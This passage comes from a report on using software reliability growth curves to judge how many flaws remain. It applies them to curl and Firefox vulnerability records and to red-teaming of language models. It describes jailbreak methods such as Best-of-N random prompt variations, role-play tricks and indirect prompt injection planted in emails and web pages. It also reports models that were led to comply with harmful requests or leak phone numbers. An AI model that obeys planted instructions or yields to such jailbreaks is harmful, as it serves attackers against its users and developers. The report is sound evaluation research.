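On 7 October, Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced 22 more vulnerabilities, one of high severity. Stenberg's *curl 8.23.0* (2026) gives the final number as 24. The table shows the four releases from April to October.

| Release | Date | Days since last release | Vulnerabilities fixed | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
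| 8.20.0 | 29 April | 49 | 8 | 4.9 |
| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 56 | 18 | 9.6 |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 70 | 9 | 3.9 |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 42 | 24 | 17.1 |

The dip in September is misleading. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg explains that the maintainers took July off from vulnerability reports and expected some people to hold theirs until August. The last two releases together fixed 33 vulnerabilities in 112 days, or 8.8 every 30 days, which is close to the rate in June.

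Many of these flaws were old, judging by the first affected versions listed in curl's *CVEs*. Of the nine published in September, six were already present in the 7.x versions, the last of which came out in early 2023, and five had been in curl for more than six years. Of the 21 latest entries at that time, including 12 from June, 11 date from 7.x versions, and one goes back to version 7.7, released in 2001.

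All 21 flaws were present in version 8.20.0, released a week before the Mythos report. The high-severity flaw in the October batch was also present; Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026) traces it to version 8.12.0, released in February 2025. Mythos found at most one of these 22 flaws, so the scan missed about twenty that people found within the next few months.

The high-severity flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading data to it. In *A UAF turned RCE* (2026), Stenberg rates the chance of a successful attack as slim, because many conditions would have to be right at once. A researcher at Anthropic found this memory-safety vulnerability with OSS Scanner, the company's service for checking open-source code. The May scan had reported no vulnerabilities of this kind.

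Most of the October batch came from the security company AISLE, which combined its own AI tools with a team of engineers. Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) credits AISLE with 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, and links to the company's announcement that 18 of them were being published with that release. Research effort also increased. According to AISLE (2026), Stenberg's post about the single Mythos finding prompted a wave of research on curl.

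In November, OSS Scanner sent the project another 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. They had also become stricter about what counted as a vulnerability, so the low confirmation rate is only weak evidence that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities was shrinking.

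The remaining faults may be numerous but mostly harmless. Stenberg (2026) complains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that AI tools keep finding odd combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, and that the number of possible combinations is almost infinite. Like the rarest faults in Adams's IBM data, flaws in these combinations could keep a discovery curve rising for years while adding little risk for a typical user.

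### Switching methods

The most direct way to test a plateau is to try a different method on the same code. If it quickly finds many old faults, the plateau reflected the limits of the first method. This happened with curl, where searches after May quickly found many old faults that the Mythos scan had missed. The same check would be useful when a red team stops finding new flaws in a language model.

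If the second method finds little, there may be few faults left, or it may have the same blind spots as the first method, or it may simply be weak. Testers can learn more by running it on the code as it was before any repairs. If it finds most of the faults that the first method found and few others, the two methods detect much the same kinds of faults. If it finds few of the same faults and many new ones, they detect different kinds, and there may well be other faults that neither can detect.

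A fair comparison also needs equal effort. At both Mozilla and curl, new tools arrived along with more people and more hours of searching. Continuing the old method alongside the new one, and logging the time spent on each, would help separate the effect of the tools from that of the extra effort. Even controlled comparisons are often flawed. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every one.

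### Planting known faults

Engineers can also add faults to a copy of the program and see how many the testers find. This is called fault seeding. If testers find k of the K planted faults and n real ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, the estimated number of real faults is

n × K/k

Suppose that engineers plant 50 faults in the 500-fault program before the ten months of testing with method A. If A can reach all 50, testers will probably find every one, and the formula gives 99 real faults. If A can reach only 10, testers will find about 10, and the formula gives 99 × 50/10 = 495, which is almost right. But to choose that proportion, the engineers would need to know that A can't reach four fifths of the real faults, which is what they are trying to discover.

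Seeding is better at revealing a blind spot than at estimating a total. If testers find none of 20 planted timing errors, they probably can't find real ones either, and a plateau in discoveries doesn't indicate how many there are. If they find all 20, probably few real timing errors of similar difficulty remain. The result doesn't apply to kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

Even the people who plant faults may not know which ones testers can reach. *V-Fuzz* (2019) used LAVA-M, a set of programs with artificial bugs that each print an identifying number when triggered. The V-Fuzz fuzzer triggered several bugs that LAVA-M's creators had been unable to trigger themselves.

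### The age of new discoveries

Stenberg's *Approaching zero bugs?* proposes a test that needs no planted faults. If tools can find nearly every problem, they should soon run out of old ones and find only those that developers have just introduced. The age of newly found vulnerabilities should then fall towards zero, and developers should have fewer bugs to fix.

In the spring of 2026, curl met neither condition, since neither the average age of its vulnerabilities when found nor the number of bug fixes had begun to fall. Stenberg concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs, but warned that one project is weak evidence. Later releases are consistent with his conclusion. The September vulnerabilities included many old ones, and developers fixed 6.7 bugs a day in the cycle that ended in October, up from 5.8 in the cycle that ended in April.

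The average that Stenberg plotted covers every vulnerability ever found in curl, so it changes slowly. If all nine September vulnerabilities had been brand new, the average for all 215 would have dropped by only about 4 percent. The ages of each new batch would show a change much sooner, although batches this small vary a lot by chance.

Finding old faults is strong evidence that earlier searches missed some, but finding recent faults is much weaker evidence that the old ones are gone. Suppose the developers of the 500-fault program keep adding five faults a month that method A can find. Once A has cleared the original 100, the faults it finds will be two months old on average, and the program will pass Stenberg's test with 400 old faults still in the code.

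The age of the bugs found also depends on where people look. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces a set of repairs, researchers use AI to search for mistakes in them and for similar flaws elsewhere. These searches can turn up both new mistakes and flaws that are decades old. Mozilla plans to scan each change to Firefox as developers submit it, which will reveal many recent bugs regardless of how many old ones remain. To keep the test informative, developers would need to record those bugs separately from the ones found by repeatedly searching the whole program.

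## What counts as one flaw

Testers need to know which findings are the same flaw, both to compare two testing methods and to plot a discovery curve, where each finding either adds one to the count or repeats an earlier one. In software, two failures usually count as one fault if a single fix removes both. A language model has no faulty line of code to fix, so its testers need another rule, and their choice can determine whether the curve levels off.

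### Counting by repair

The CVE list has used more than one counting rule. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes an older rule under which bugs of the same type in the same version of a product shared one identifier. A researcher who reported five such bugs within a day received only one identifier. But security experts disagreed on whether "type" meant a bug's cause, its effect or the way an attacker would use it. HSSEDI proposed giving bugs separate identifiers if developers could fix them independently.

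Grouping had already caused disputes. In 2013, a contributor to a security mailing list objected to the use of a single identifier for about 20 problems in the Linux kernel. MITRE, the organization that ran the CVE list, replied that established CVE practice did not require one identifier per bug and that any appearance of such a rule was "by accident".

The CVE Program's current rules, the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), use the independent-fix test. Under MITRE's earlier guide, *CVE Counting Rules*, the test is whether developers could write a fix for one bug alone. Three bugs that could be fixed separately count as three, even if a single patch repairs them all. If one error can occur only as a result of another, the two count as one.

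Applying the test still takes judgment. The rules recommend one identifier when it is unclear whether two bugs can be fixed independently, and separate identifiers when it is unclear whether two products share the same vulnerable code. A flaw that was incompletely repaired may get a new identifier or keep the old one, and the organizations that assign identifiers may merge or split them later. Rule changes don't apply to existing entries, so a long record can mix several ways of counting. A curve fitted to that record may bend because the rules changed, even if people kept finding bugs at the same rate.

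Some repairs remove a whole class of faults. Researchers had sent Mozilla several ways to escape Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit properties. Mozilla responded by freezing these prototypes by default, and later saw in its logs that AI agents had tried this method many times and failed. The reports could count as several vulnerabilities or as one weakness in the design. The change probably also blocked attacks that nobody had reported, whereas in a fixed-fault model each repair removes exactly one fault.

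### Different counts for the same browser

The count also depends on the database. Nguyen and Massacci describe a memory flaw in Firefox 13 that had one advisory from Mozilla, three reports in Mozilla's bug tracker and three entries in the National Vulnerability Database. For their study of browsers, they created as many as five data sets per release. One contained every database entry that listed the release, another contained only the entries that the vendor's advisories confirmed, and others counted individual bug reports.

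Massacci and Nguyen, in *Which is the Right Source for Vulnerability Studies?*, found 253 security bugs for Firefox 2.0 in Mozilla's own sources. Combining those sources with the national database and the history of the code raised the total to 423. Mozilla's records showed where developers had fixed a bug but not every older version that contained it. The count from Mozilla's sources therefore left out many flaws in Firefox 2.0, especially those found after Mozilla stopped supporting that version.

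Mozilla's grouping of the bugs it found internally made a much larger difference. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 316 of these bugs, which Mozilla listed under three identifiers covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. NIST's *CVE-2026-74987* (2026), which Mozilla updated on 18 August, still covered several internally found bugs. By November Mozilla had switched to separate advisories, which Braun and Kerschbaumer explain as preparation for a possible change to the CVE rules. For a release like Firefox 150, that policy would turn 3 entries into 316 with no change in the browser. Vendors don't have to assign identifiers to bugs they find themselves, so another company with the same 316 bugs might publish none.

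### Possible units for a language model

The independent-fix test works poorly for language models. Developers can block one exact prompt, but a user can reword it. Retraining the model to handle that prompt will usually change its answers to many other prompts. Testers could count any of the following units instead.

| Unit | Two findings are the same if | Fixing one means |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the text is identical | blocking that text |
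| Family of prompts | the wording or meaning is similar enough | making the model respond safely to the whole family |
| Attack technique | both use the same trick, such as role-play | making the trick fail for every request |
| Harmful behaviour | the model does the same harmful thing | preventing it however people ask |
| Internal mechanism | the same process inside the model causes both | changing that process so that both failures stop |

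An early experiment shows how much these counts can differ. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for a chatbot and used a classifier, a program trained to sort text, to flag offensive replies. Of 500,000 different questions, 18,444 produced an offensive reply, which would be 18,444 flaws if each prompt counted as one. In another version, the researchers rewarded the question-writing model for provoking offensive replies. Its questions succeeded more than 40 percent of the time, but 78 percent of them contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Counting each of those questions as a separate flaw would mostly count the same weakness repeatedly.

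To look for patterns, Perez and colleagues sorted the 18,444 questions into 100 families. They represented each word as a list of numbers, averaged the lists for each question and grouped questions with similar averages. They chose the number 100 in advance and could have chosen 50 or 1,000, so it is not an estimate of how many weaknesses the chatbot had. Averaging also ignores word order, so "Can a guard hurt a prisoner?" and "Can a prisoner hurt a guard?" would have identical averages. One family mixed questions about theft, invisibility and a day without rules, which a human judge might have separated.

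The harmful behaviour is a broader unit. When the researchers asked the chatbot for phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one. These replies included 2,790 different numbers, 479 of which appeared in the training data. The results could be counted as 3,206 failures, 2,790 invented or leaked numbers, 479 memorized numbers, or the single behaviour of giving out phone numbers. A filter on phone numbers would stop nearly all of these replies, while deleting one person's number from the training data would address only that number. The most useful count therefore depends on which repair developers plan to make.

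Counting mechanisms would come closest to the software rule but would require knowing why the model failed. Perez and colleagues traced one offensive joke to text that occurred 546 times in the training data. Developers could remove that text, train a new model and see which failures disappear. To show that two failures share a process inside the model, developers would have to find and change that process, then check that both failures stopped and the model otherwise still worked normally.

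### How red teams and the CVE list count

More recent automated red-teaming reports usually try to remove duplicates. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports 47 validated vulnerabilities in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Human experts found 12 using the same number of queries. The 47 include 12 new attack patterns and fall into six categories, such as revealing private data and misusing tools. The paper describes its vulnerabilities as unique but gives no rule for deciding when two prompts expose the same one.

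It does set a minimum diversity score of 0.7 for the whole set of prompts. This discourages near-copies but can't determine whether two particular prompts belong together. Without the minimum, the diversity score fell from 0.81 to 0.42, and the system found 39 vulnerabilities instead of 47. When another test removed the requirement to cover many categories, the system found 44 vulnerabilities, almost as many as the full system, but they fell into only two of the six categories that the full system covered.

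A pairwise threshold would be more explicit. Suppose a team merges prompts whose similarity is at least 0.8, where 1 means identical. Prompts A and B score 0.85, as do B and C, but A and C score 0.6. The three prompts count as one flaw if B can link A and C, but as at least two if every pair must meet the threshold. Linking also makes the running count depend on the order of discovery. A team that finds A and C first will count two flaws, then have to reduce the count to one when it finds B. The discovery curve would then fall, which no growth model allows.

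Human judges can decide which findings to merge, but they may disagree. In the GPT-OSS-20B study, experts scored each vulnerability, and the paper mentions measuring their agreement but doesn't give the result. A useful measure of agreement on merging has to correct for chance, because a simple percentage would be misleading. If two judges sorted 1,000 prompts at random into 60 equal groups, they would still agree on about 97 percent of pairs, because both would separate almost every pair.

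Automated judges can also add false findings. Perez and colleagues used a classifier that flagged about 3.7 percent of replies to the 500,000 questions. If it caught every offensive reply but also flagged 1 percent of harmless ones, about a quarter of the replies it flagged would be harmless.

Public vulnerability lists use narrower definitions. The CVE Program does not allow organizations to reject a flaw solely because it involves AI, but a vulnerability should have a security impact. Bypassing an inherently imperfect detection or protection technique usually does not qualify. A prompt that makes an assistant reveal another customer's records would probably receive a CVE identifier. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, might not, so a red team could find hundreds of jailbreaks without adding any entries to the CVE list.

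### An invented example

Suppose a red team works equally hard for four weeks and finds 250 successful prompts each week. The table shows the cumulative count under four rules. All the counts are invented. The last column applies the two-period formula from the Goel–Okumoto model, with weeks 1 and 2 as the first period and weeks 3 and 4 as the second.

| Rule | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Estimated remaining |
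|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every prompt | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 | no finite value |
| Merge near-identical wording | 115 | 220 | 315 | 400 | 810 |
| Merge prompts from the same family | 34 | 48 | 56 | 60 | 4 |
| Merge prompts that cause the same behaviour | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The same 1,000 prompts give 400 flaws if the team counts wordings, 60 if it counts families and 9 if it counts behaviours. In the fourth week, the curve for wordings is still climbing almost steadily and the curve for families is nearly flat. The curve for behaviours stopped rising after the second week. A manager could use the same test to argue that the team had found a third of the flaws or all of them.

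Counting families instead of individual wordings changes the shape of the discovery curve as well as the count, because testers find wordings one at a time and a family is easier to find than any of its members. Suppose a family has 50 wordings, each with a detection rate of 0.001 per hour. After 50 hours, testers should expect to have found two or three of the wordings, but there is a 92 percent chance that they have found the family. Broader units therefore tend to have higher detection rates, and their curves level off sooner.

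An estimate of zero remaining behaviours would not mean the model is safe, because users could still trigger the nine known ones with untested wordings. The list may also be incomplete. If testers sort every finding into categories chosen in advance, the curve must level off at or below the number of categories. In the GPT-OSS-20B study, the count of categories could not have exceeded six.

The team should choose its main counting rule before it sees the curve and apply the rule to the whole record. It should also keep every prompt and reply so that analysts can recount the findings under other rules.

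### Weighting by severity

A discovery curve can be hard to interpret if a rude reply and a leaked password count equally. Participants at a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026) similarly said that more software vulnerabilities do not automatically mean greater risk. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla bases high ratings on symptoms such as memory errors, usually without building an attack, so some of the 180 may be impossible to exploit in practice.

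The GPT-OSS-20B study gives each vulnerability four scores from 1 to 10. Severity makes up 40 percent of the total, while breadth, novelty and reproducibility make up 20 percent each. A total of 7 or more is classed as high severity, and 21 of the 47 vulnerabilities reached it. But novelty can change the classification even when the harm is the same. A flaw that scores 9 for severity and 7 for both breadth and reproducibility totals 8.0 if its novelty is 8, but 6.8 if its novelty is 2. As similar attacks become public, new findings will tend to score lower for novelty. A curve of "high-severity" flaws could then level off even if testers kept finding equally harmful ones.

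Adding up severity points instead of counting flaws can make a growth model's confidence limits wrong. Suppose a severe flaw is worth 10 points and a minor one is worth 1. An average of 20 points a week could come from two severe flaws or 20 minor ones. If the flaws arrive as a Poisson process, the weekly total typically varies by about 14 points in the first case and 4.5 in the second. A growth model that treated the points as ordinary counts would give the same confidence limits for both. Fitting a separate curve to each severity level avoids this, but some levels may have very few findings.

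### Failures that happen only some of the time

Software can fail intermittently. Several of the Firefox bugs that Mozilla published depend on the exact timing of two operations, but the faulty code is there even when the program works. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a harmful reply once and a safe one the next time. Whether that prompt gets counted depends on how often testers try it.

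Suppose that 20 prompts always cause a failure and another 1,000 each cause one 2 percent of the time. If testers try each prompt once, they should expect to find about 40 failing prompts. If they try each one ten times and count any failure, they should expect to find about 203. If they count only prompts that fail at least five times out of ten, they will almost certainly find just the original 20. If any failure counts, repeating old prompts makes the discovery curve rise even if nobody thinks of a new attack. Testers therefore need to record the number of attempts per prompt as well as the number of prompts.

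Some harms can be detected only by comparing many replies. Perez and colleagues asked a chatbot the same questions about many groups of people and compared how often its replies were offensive. The bias was a difference between these rates, so the number of biases testers count depends on which groups they compare and how large a difference they require.

Intermittent failures also make it harder to know when a repair has worked. Suppose retraining lowers a prompt's failure rate from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. Ten attempts would then have a 99 percent chance of producing no failures, so testers would probably mark the flaw as fixed. If users sent the prompt a million times, the model would still fail about 1,000 times. Testers need to set a maximum acceptable failure rate and run enough attempts to check it. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, they would need about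 300 attempts without a failure.

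## Reading red-team findings as a growth curve

Growth models have the best chance of working when a red team has settled on a counting rule and the developer leaves the language model's weights, instructions and filters unchanged while the team works, because the flaws then stay the same during the count. But published red-team results often show a different curve from the one growth models describe.

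### Success curves and discovery curves

A success curve shows the share of harmful requests that a model has complied with at least once after a given number of attempts at each, usually for a fixed list of requests. A discovery curve counts the distinct flaws that testers have found. If one technique works on all ten requests in a list, the success curve reaches 100 percent, but a discovery curve that counts techniques reaches only one. If five techniques work on the same request and nothing works on the other nine, the success curve stops at 10 percent and the discovery curve reaches five.

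*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses the term "discovery curves" for the chance that a harmful request has succeeded by the time testers have tried a given number of strategies. These are success curves, because each request drops out of the analysis at its first success.

A success curve is easier to extend than a discovery curve because the researchers wrote the list of requests and know how many it contains, whereas a growth model has to estimate the total number of flaws.

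### How success grows with attempts

If each attempt at a request has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent after 100 attempts and 63 percent after 1,000. Requests differ in difficulty, so the curve for a whole list climbs more gradually, as it does for a program with some faults that are easy to find and others that are hard.

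Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent up to 10,000 random variations of 159 harmful requests to several models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 41 percent of the requests within 100 attempts and 78 percent within 10,000. The results roughly followed a power law,

−ln S = aN^(−b)

where S is the share of requests that have succeeded and a and b are fitted constants. A power law through the two Claude results gives 62 percent at 1,000 attempts and 88 percent at 100,000.

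Hughes and colleagues used only the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points, but the forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates. Some curves also flattened because of grading errors. The team stopped testing a request once the automatic grader recorded a success, but human reviewers later rejected some of those successes. Those requests then counted as unbroken, even though the team had not made the remaining attempts.

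*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar law by giving each request its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. After many attempts, the share of requests that have never succeeded falls in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of attempts. A small α means that many requests have success rates close to zero. If 40 percent of requests have never succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16 percent should remain after 1,000. Over a long test, the share of undiscovered faults in Littlewood's 1981 model falls in the same way.

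Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points (their introduction gives 1.25), compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that a test with one attempt per request can rank attacks wrongly. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

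Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In tests on small open models, the exponent, which a power law holds constant, rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. Biroli proposes a model in which extremely hard requests are rarer than a beta distribution implies. When this model was fitted to 100 variations per request and extrapolated to 10,000, its predicted share of unbroken requests was off by a factor of about 1.2 on each of two language models, compared with about 1.7 and 2 for Feng and colleagues' method. However, Biroli's fit relied on heavy sampling, with 300 replies to each variation, or 30,000 per request.

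Other researchers had reported that success curves eventually become exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests on the list. Once only the hardest request is likely to remain unbroken, its success rate alone determines the rest of the curve. A longer list delays the shift to an exponential. The Goel–Okumoto curve is also exponential, but fitting it to such data would only recover the number of requests on the list, which the researchers already knew.

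The curves also depend heavily on which judge labels the replies. In Biroli's tests, one automatic judge labeled 4.4 percent of the replies unsafe and another labeled 0.3 percent unsafe. A blind human check confirmed only 14 percent of the first judge's unsafe verdicts and 79 percent of the second's.

### Forecasting rare behaviours from small samples

A model that behaves well on a thousand test prompts may still fail on a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast such failures before seeing any. For each test prompt, they measured the probability p of a harmful reply, which may be tiny but is rarely zero. They then studied how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

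The method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assumes that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. It fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to larger numbers of prompts. If the assumption holds, each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the magnitude of ln p for the highest probability by the same factor. For example, if the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the magnitude of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases would shrink it to 2.7 and then 1.8, giving probabilities of about one in 460 and one in 60.

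Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. About 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34 percent were too low. Forecasts from a simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72 percent of the time. The conditions were favourable because the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts.

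A later test had worse results. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from real users and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for the next 2,050.

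Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error by source. Chance affects which scores appear in the small sample, and this tends to make the forecast too high. The true scores may also follow a curve instead of a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Finally, the sample may lack a rare, dangerous kind of prompt. In one of their experiments, such prompts made up 0.32 percent of the total. A sample of 44 prompts had about an 87 percent chance of containing none, while the 891 prompts used to check the forecast contained about three on average. If the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones, no method of fitting the line can correct the forecast. Very rare software faults cause the same problem for growth models.

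Even an accurate forecast of this kind is not an estimate of the number of flaws, because the highest probability could be the same whether the dangerous prompts exploit one weakness or fifty.

### Published records of finds against effort

No published study appears to have fitted a reliability growth model to the distinct flaws found in a language model, though several projects have published some of the data such a study would need.

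*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people tried to mislead AI agents with instructions planted in material such as emails and web pages. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. For every model, successes rose in nearly a straight line with attempts, so a growth model would give no finite total.

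But the number of successes is not the number of distinct flaws. The organizers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant with a working attack could change a few words and score again. The competition also introduced new targets in waves, which may have helped keep the line straight. The record shows that success did not become rarer over time, but it does not show whether participants kept finding new weaknesses.

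In an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. They got every model to show all 44 harmful behaviours the organizers had listed, so a curve that counted behaviours would have had to level off at 44.

Bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws, seldom record the hours spent searching. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) is an exception. Its programme received 113 jailbreak reports, and the analysis included 85 of them. To estimate effort, the researchers divided time into blocks and counted those in which participants sent queries. They chose the block length that brought the estimate closest to the hours participants reported in a survey, although people may overstate their hours.

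*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) measures how many queries it takes to find one, two, three or more unique successful attacks. The differences between these numbers are the gaps between discoveries, which the Jelinski–Moranda model uses as data. But the summary score averages the numbers, which hides whether the gaps are getting longer.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a study of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, comes closest to a usable record. It plots validated vulnerabilities over a 20-hour run. The curves for four older methods rose early and then flattened, while the new method kept finding more. With equal numbers of queries, the older methods found between 5 and 23 vulnerabilities and the new one found 47. A growth model fitted to one of the flattened curves would probably have given an estimated total far below 47.

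The study also ran the new method with three limits on the number of prompts.

| Limit on prompts | Prompts used | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 47 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 49 |
| None | about 4,700 | 52 |

The last prompt count is calculated from the study's efficiency score, which matches the number of vulnerabilities found per 100 prompts. If the first two rows came from a single test, the two-period Goel–Okumoto formula would give a total of 49 vulnerabilities, with almost nothing left to find. A logarithmic curve through the same rows predicts 51 or 52 at 4,700 prompts, very close to the actual result. But the rows come from separate runs, and chance could easily account for a difference of three.

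### An invented record with two readings

Suppose a red team tests an unchanged model with one method and has found 40 families of flaws after 1,000 attempts, 60 after 2,000, 80 after 4,000 and 100 after 8,000. The table compares these counts with an exponential curve, 104(1 − e^(−0.4t)), and a logarithmic one, 40 + 20 log₂ t, where t is the number of attempts in thousands.

| Attempts | Families found | Exponential curve | Logarithmic curve |
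|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 34 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 57 | 60 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 83 | 80 |
| 8,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 16,000 | – | 104 | 120 |
| 80,000 | – | 104 | 166 |

The exponential curve is within 6 families of the record at every point and implies that 4 families remain undiscovered. The logarithmic curve fits exactly, never levels off and predicts 66 more families by 80,000 attempts. Depending on the curve, a manager could conclude that the work was nearly finished or had hardly begun.

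The logarithmic formula fits the data exactly, but a chi-square test on the number of families found in each interval would not reject the exponential curve either (P is about 0.2), assuming each new family is an independent discovery. The logarithmic formula also gives a negative number of families before 250 attempts. Musa and Okumoto's version, which starts at zero, comes within 3 families of every data point and predicts 77 more families instead of 66.

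The curves' predictions differ much less for the near future. After 8,000 attempts, the exponential curve implies a new family about every 590 attempts and the logarithmic curve one about every 280. Over the next 1,000 attempts, they predict averages of 1.4 and 3.4 new families, which are too close for one result to distinguish the curves reliably. Over the next 8,000, they predict 4 and 20, so the result would probably rule out at least one curve.

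It might not rule out other curves, though. Littlewood's model with α = 1 also comes within 3 of every point. It levels off at 127 families, 27 of them still undiscovered, and predicts that the next 8,000 attempts will find 12 of those. If the team found 12, both of the original curves would look doubtful, but the total of 127 would still depend on the assumed shape.

### Tracking a fixed test

A growth curve could still help a team decide when to stop using a particular method. In the invented record, finding the next family will probably take a few hundred attempts whichever curve is right. If that is too many, the team can switch methods without knowing how many families remain. The team would need to keep the model, method and counting rule the same and log every attempt, including the failures. It could then score its forecasts with u-plots, as software testers do.

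Forecasts can also help divide a testing budget. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between a cheap AI model that could write many test prompts and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. The forecasts picked the better option 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always picking the option that won more often. When the highest probabilities the two options reached differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

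### Failure rates under a stated profile

For many decisions, a developer needs to know how often the model will fail in use, not how many flaws it has. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to assess reliability. A red team tests to find faults, so it favours prompts that are likely to cause failures. Its success rate is therefore a poor estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use unless analysts correct for how the team chose its prompts.

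Suppose difficult requests make up 1 percent of use but half of a 1,000-prompt test. The model fails on 10 of the 500 difficult prompts and 1 of the 500 ordinary ones. The raw failure rate is 1.1 percent, but weighting each group by its share of use gives 0.22 percent. Zhao describes this kind of correction, called importance sampling, as a way for one test to serve both purposes.

The correction requires knowing how the test's mix of prompts differs from the mix in use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that automated red-teaming usually loses this information. It proposes starting from a stated distribution of prompts and moving towards worse behaviour in stages, estimating the probability of reaching each stage from the one before. If one prompt in ten passes the first of four thresholds, and one in ten of the prompts that pass each threshold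 also passes the next, the worst behaviour has a probability of one in 10,000.

In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply the classical definition of software reliability directly, estimating the probability that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure under a stated operational profile. Suppose two firms use the same model, which fails on 0.2 percent of billing questions, 1 percent of technical questions and 4 percent of legal questions.

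| | Telephone company | Law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Billing questions | 70% | 20% |
| Technical questions | 25% | 30% |
| Legal questions | 5% | 50% |
| Failures per 100 tasks | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Chance of 100 tasks without failure | 55% | 9% |

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also allow for disagreement about what to expect before testing. Suppose a model fails once in 100 test tasks. An engineer whose prior belief is equivalent to having seen one failure in 10 earlier tasks would now estimate a failure rate of 1.8 percent. An engineer whose prior is equivalent to one failure in 1,000 would estimate 0.18 percent. Their method reports results for a range of prior beliefs instead of choosing one. It assumes that tasks are independent and that each begins in a fresh session, so it does not cover long conversations or agents that carry information from one task to the next.

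These estimates require a profile of future use, but not the number of undiscovered flaws. Zhao says they cannot replace separate arguments about safety and security.

### Attackers, shared techniques and unlimited inputs

Attackers choose prompts they expect to work and change their approach when a prompt fails, so their attempts don't follow an operational profile. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and could try a successful strategy on other models. A flaw's detection rate then depends on what attackers have already learned, whereas most growth models assume that each flaw's rate is constant. Jones and colleagues' forecasts also exclude adaptation, so they may be too low for an attacker who learns from each reply.

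Red-team discoveries that share a technique are not independent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a reusable attack that worked on 58 percent of the target behaviours with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 percent with Llama 3.3 70B. Once someone finds such an attack, many more successes can follow within hours. If analysts count each success as a separate flaw, the burst will make a growth model's confidence limits too narrow, as clusters of software faults do.

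*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers a correction for near-duplicates. It breaks each attack into components, ignores the components that all the attacks share and measures how much of the rest each pair has in common. If n equally weighted attacks all have a similarity of r with one another, the effective number of attacks is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

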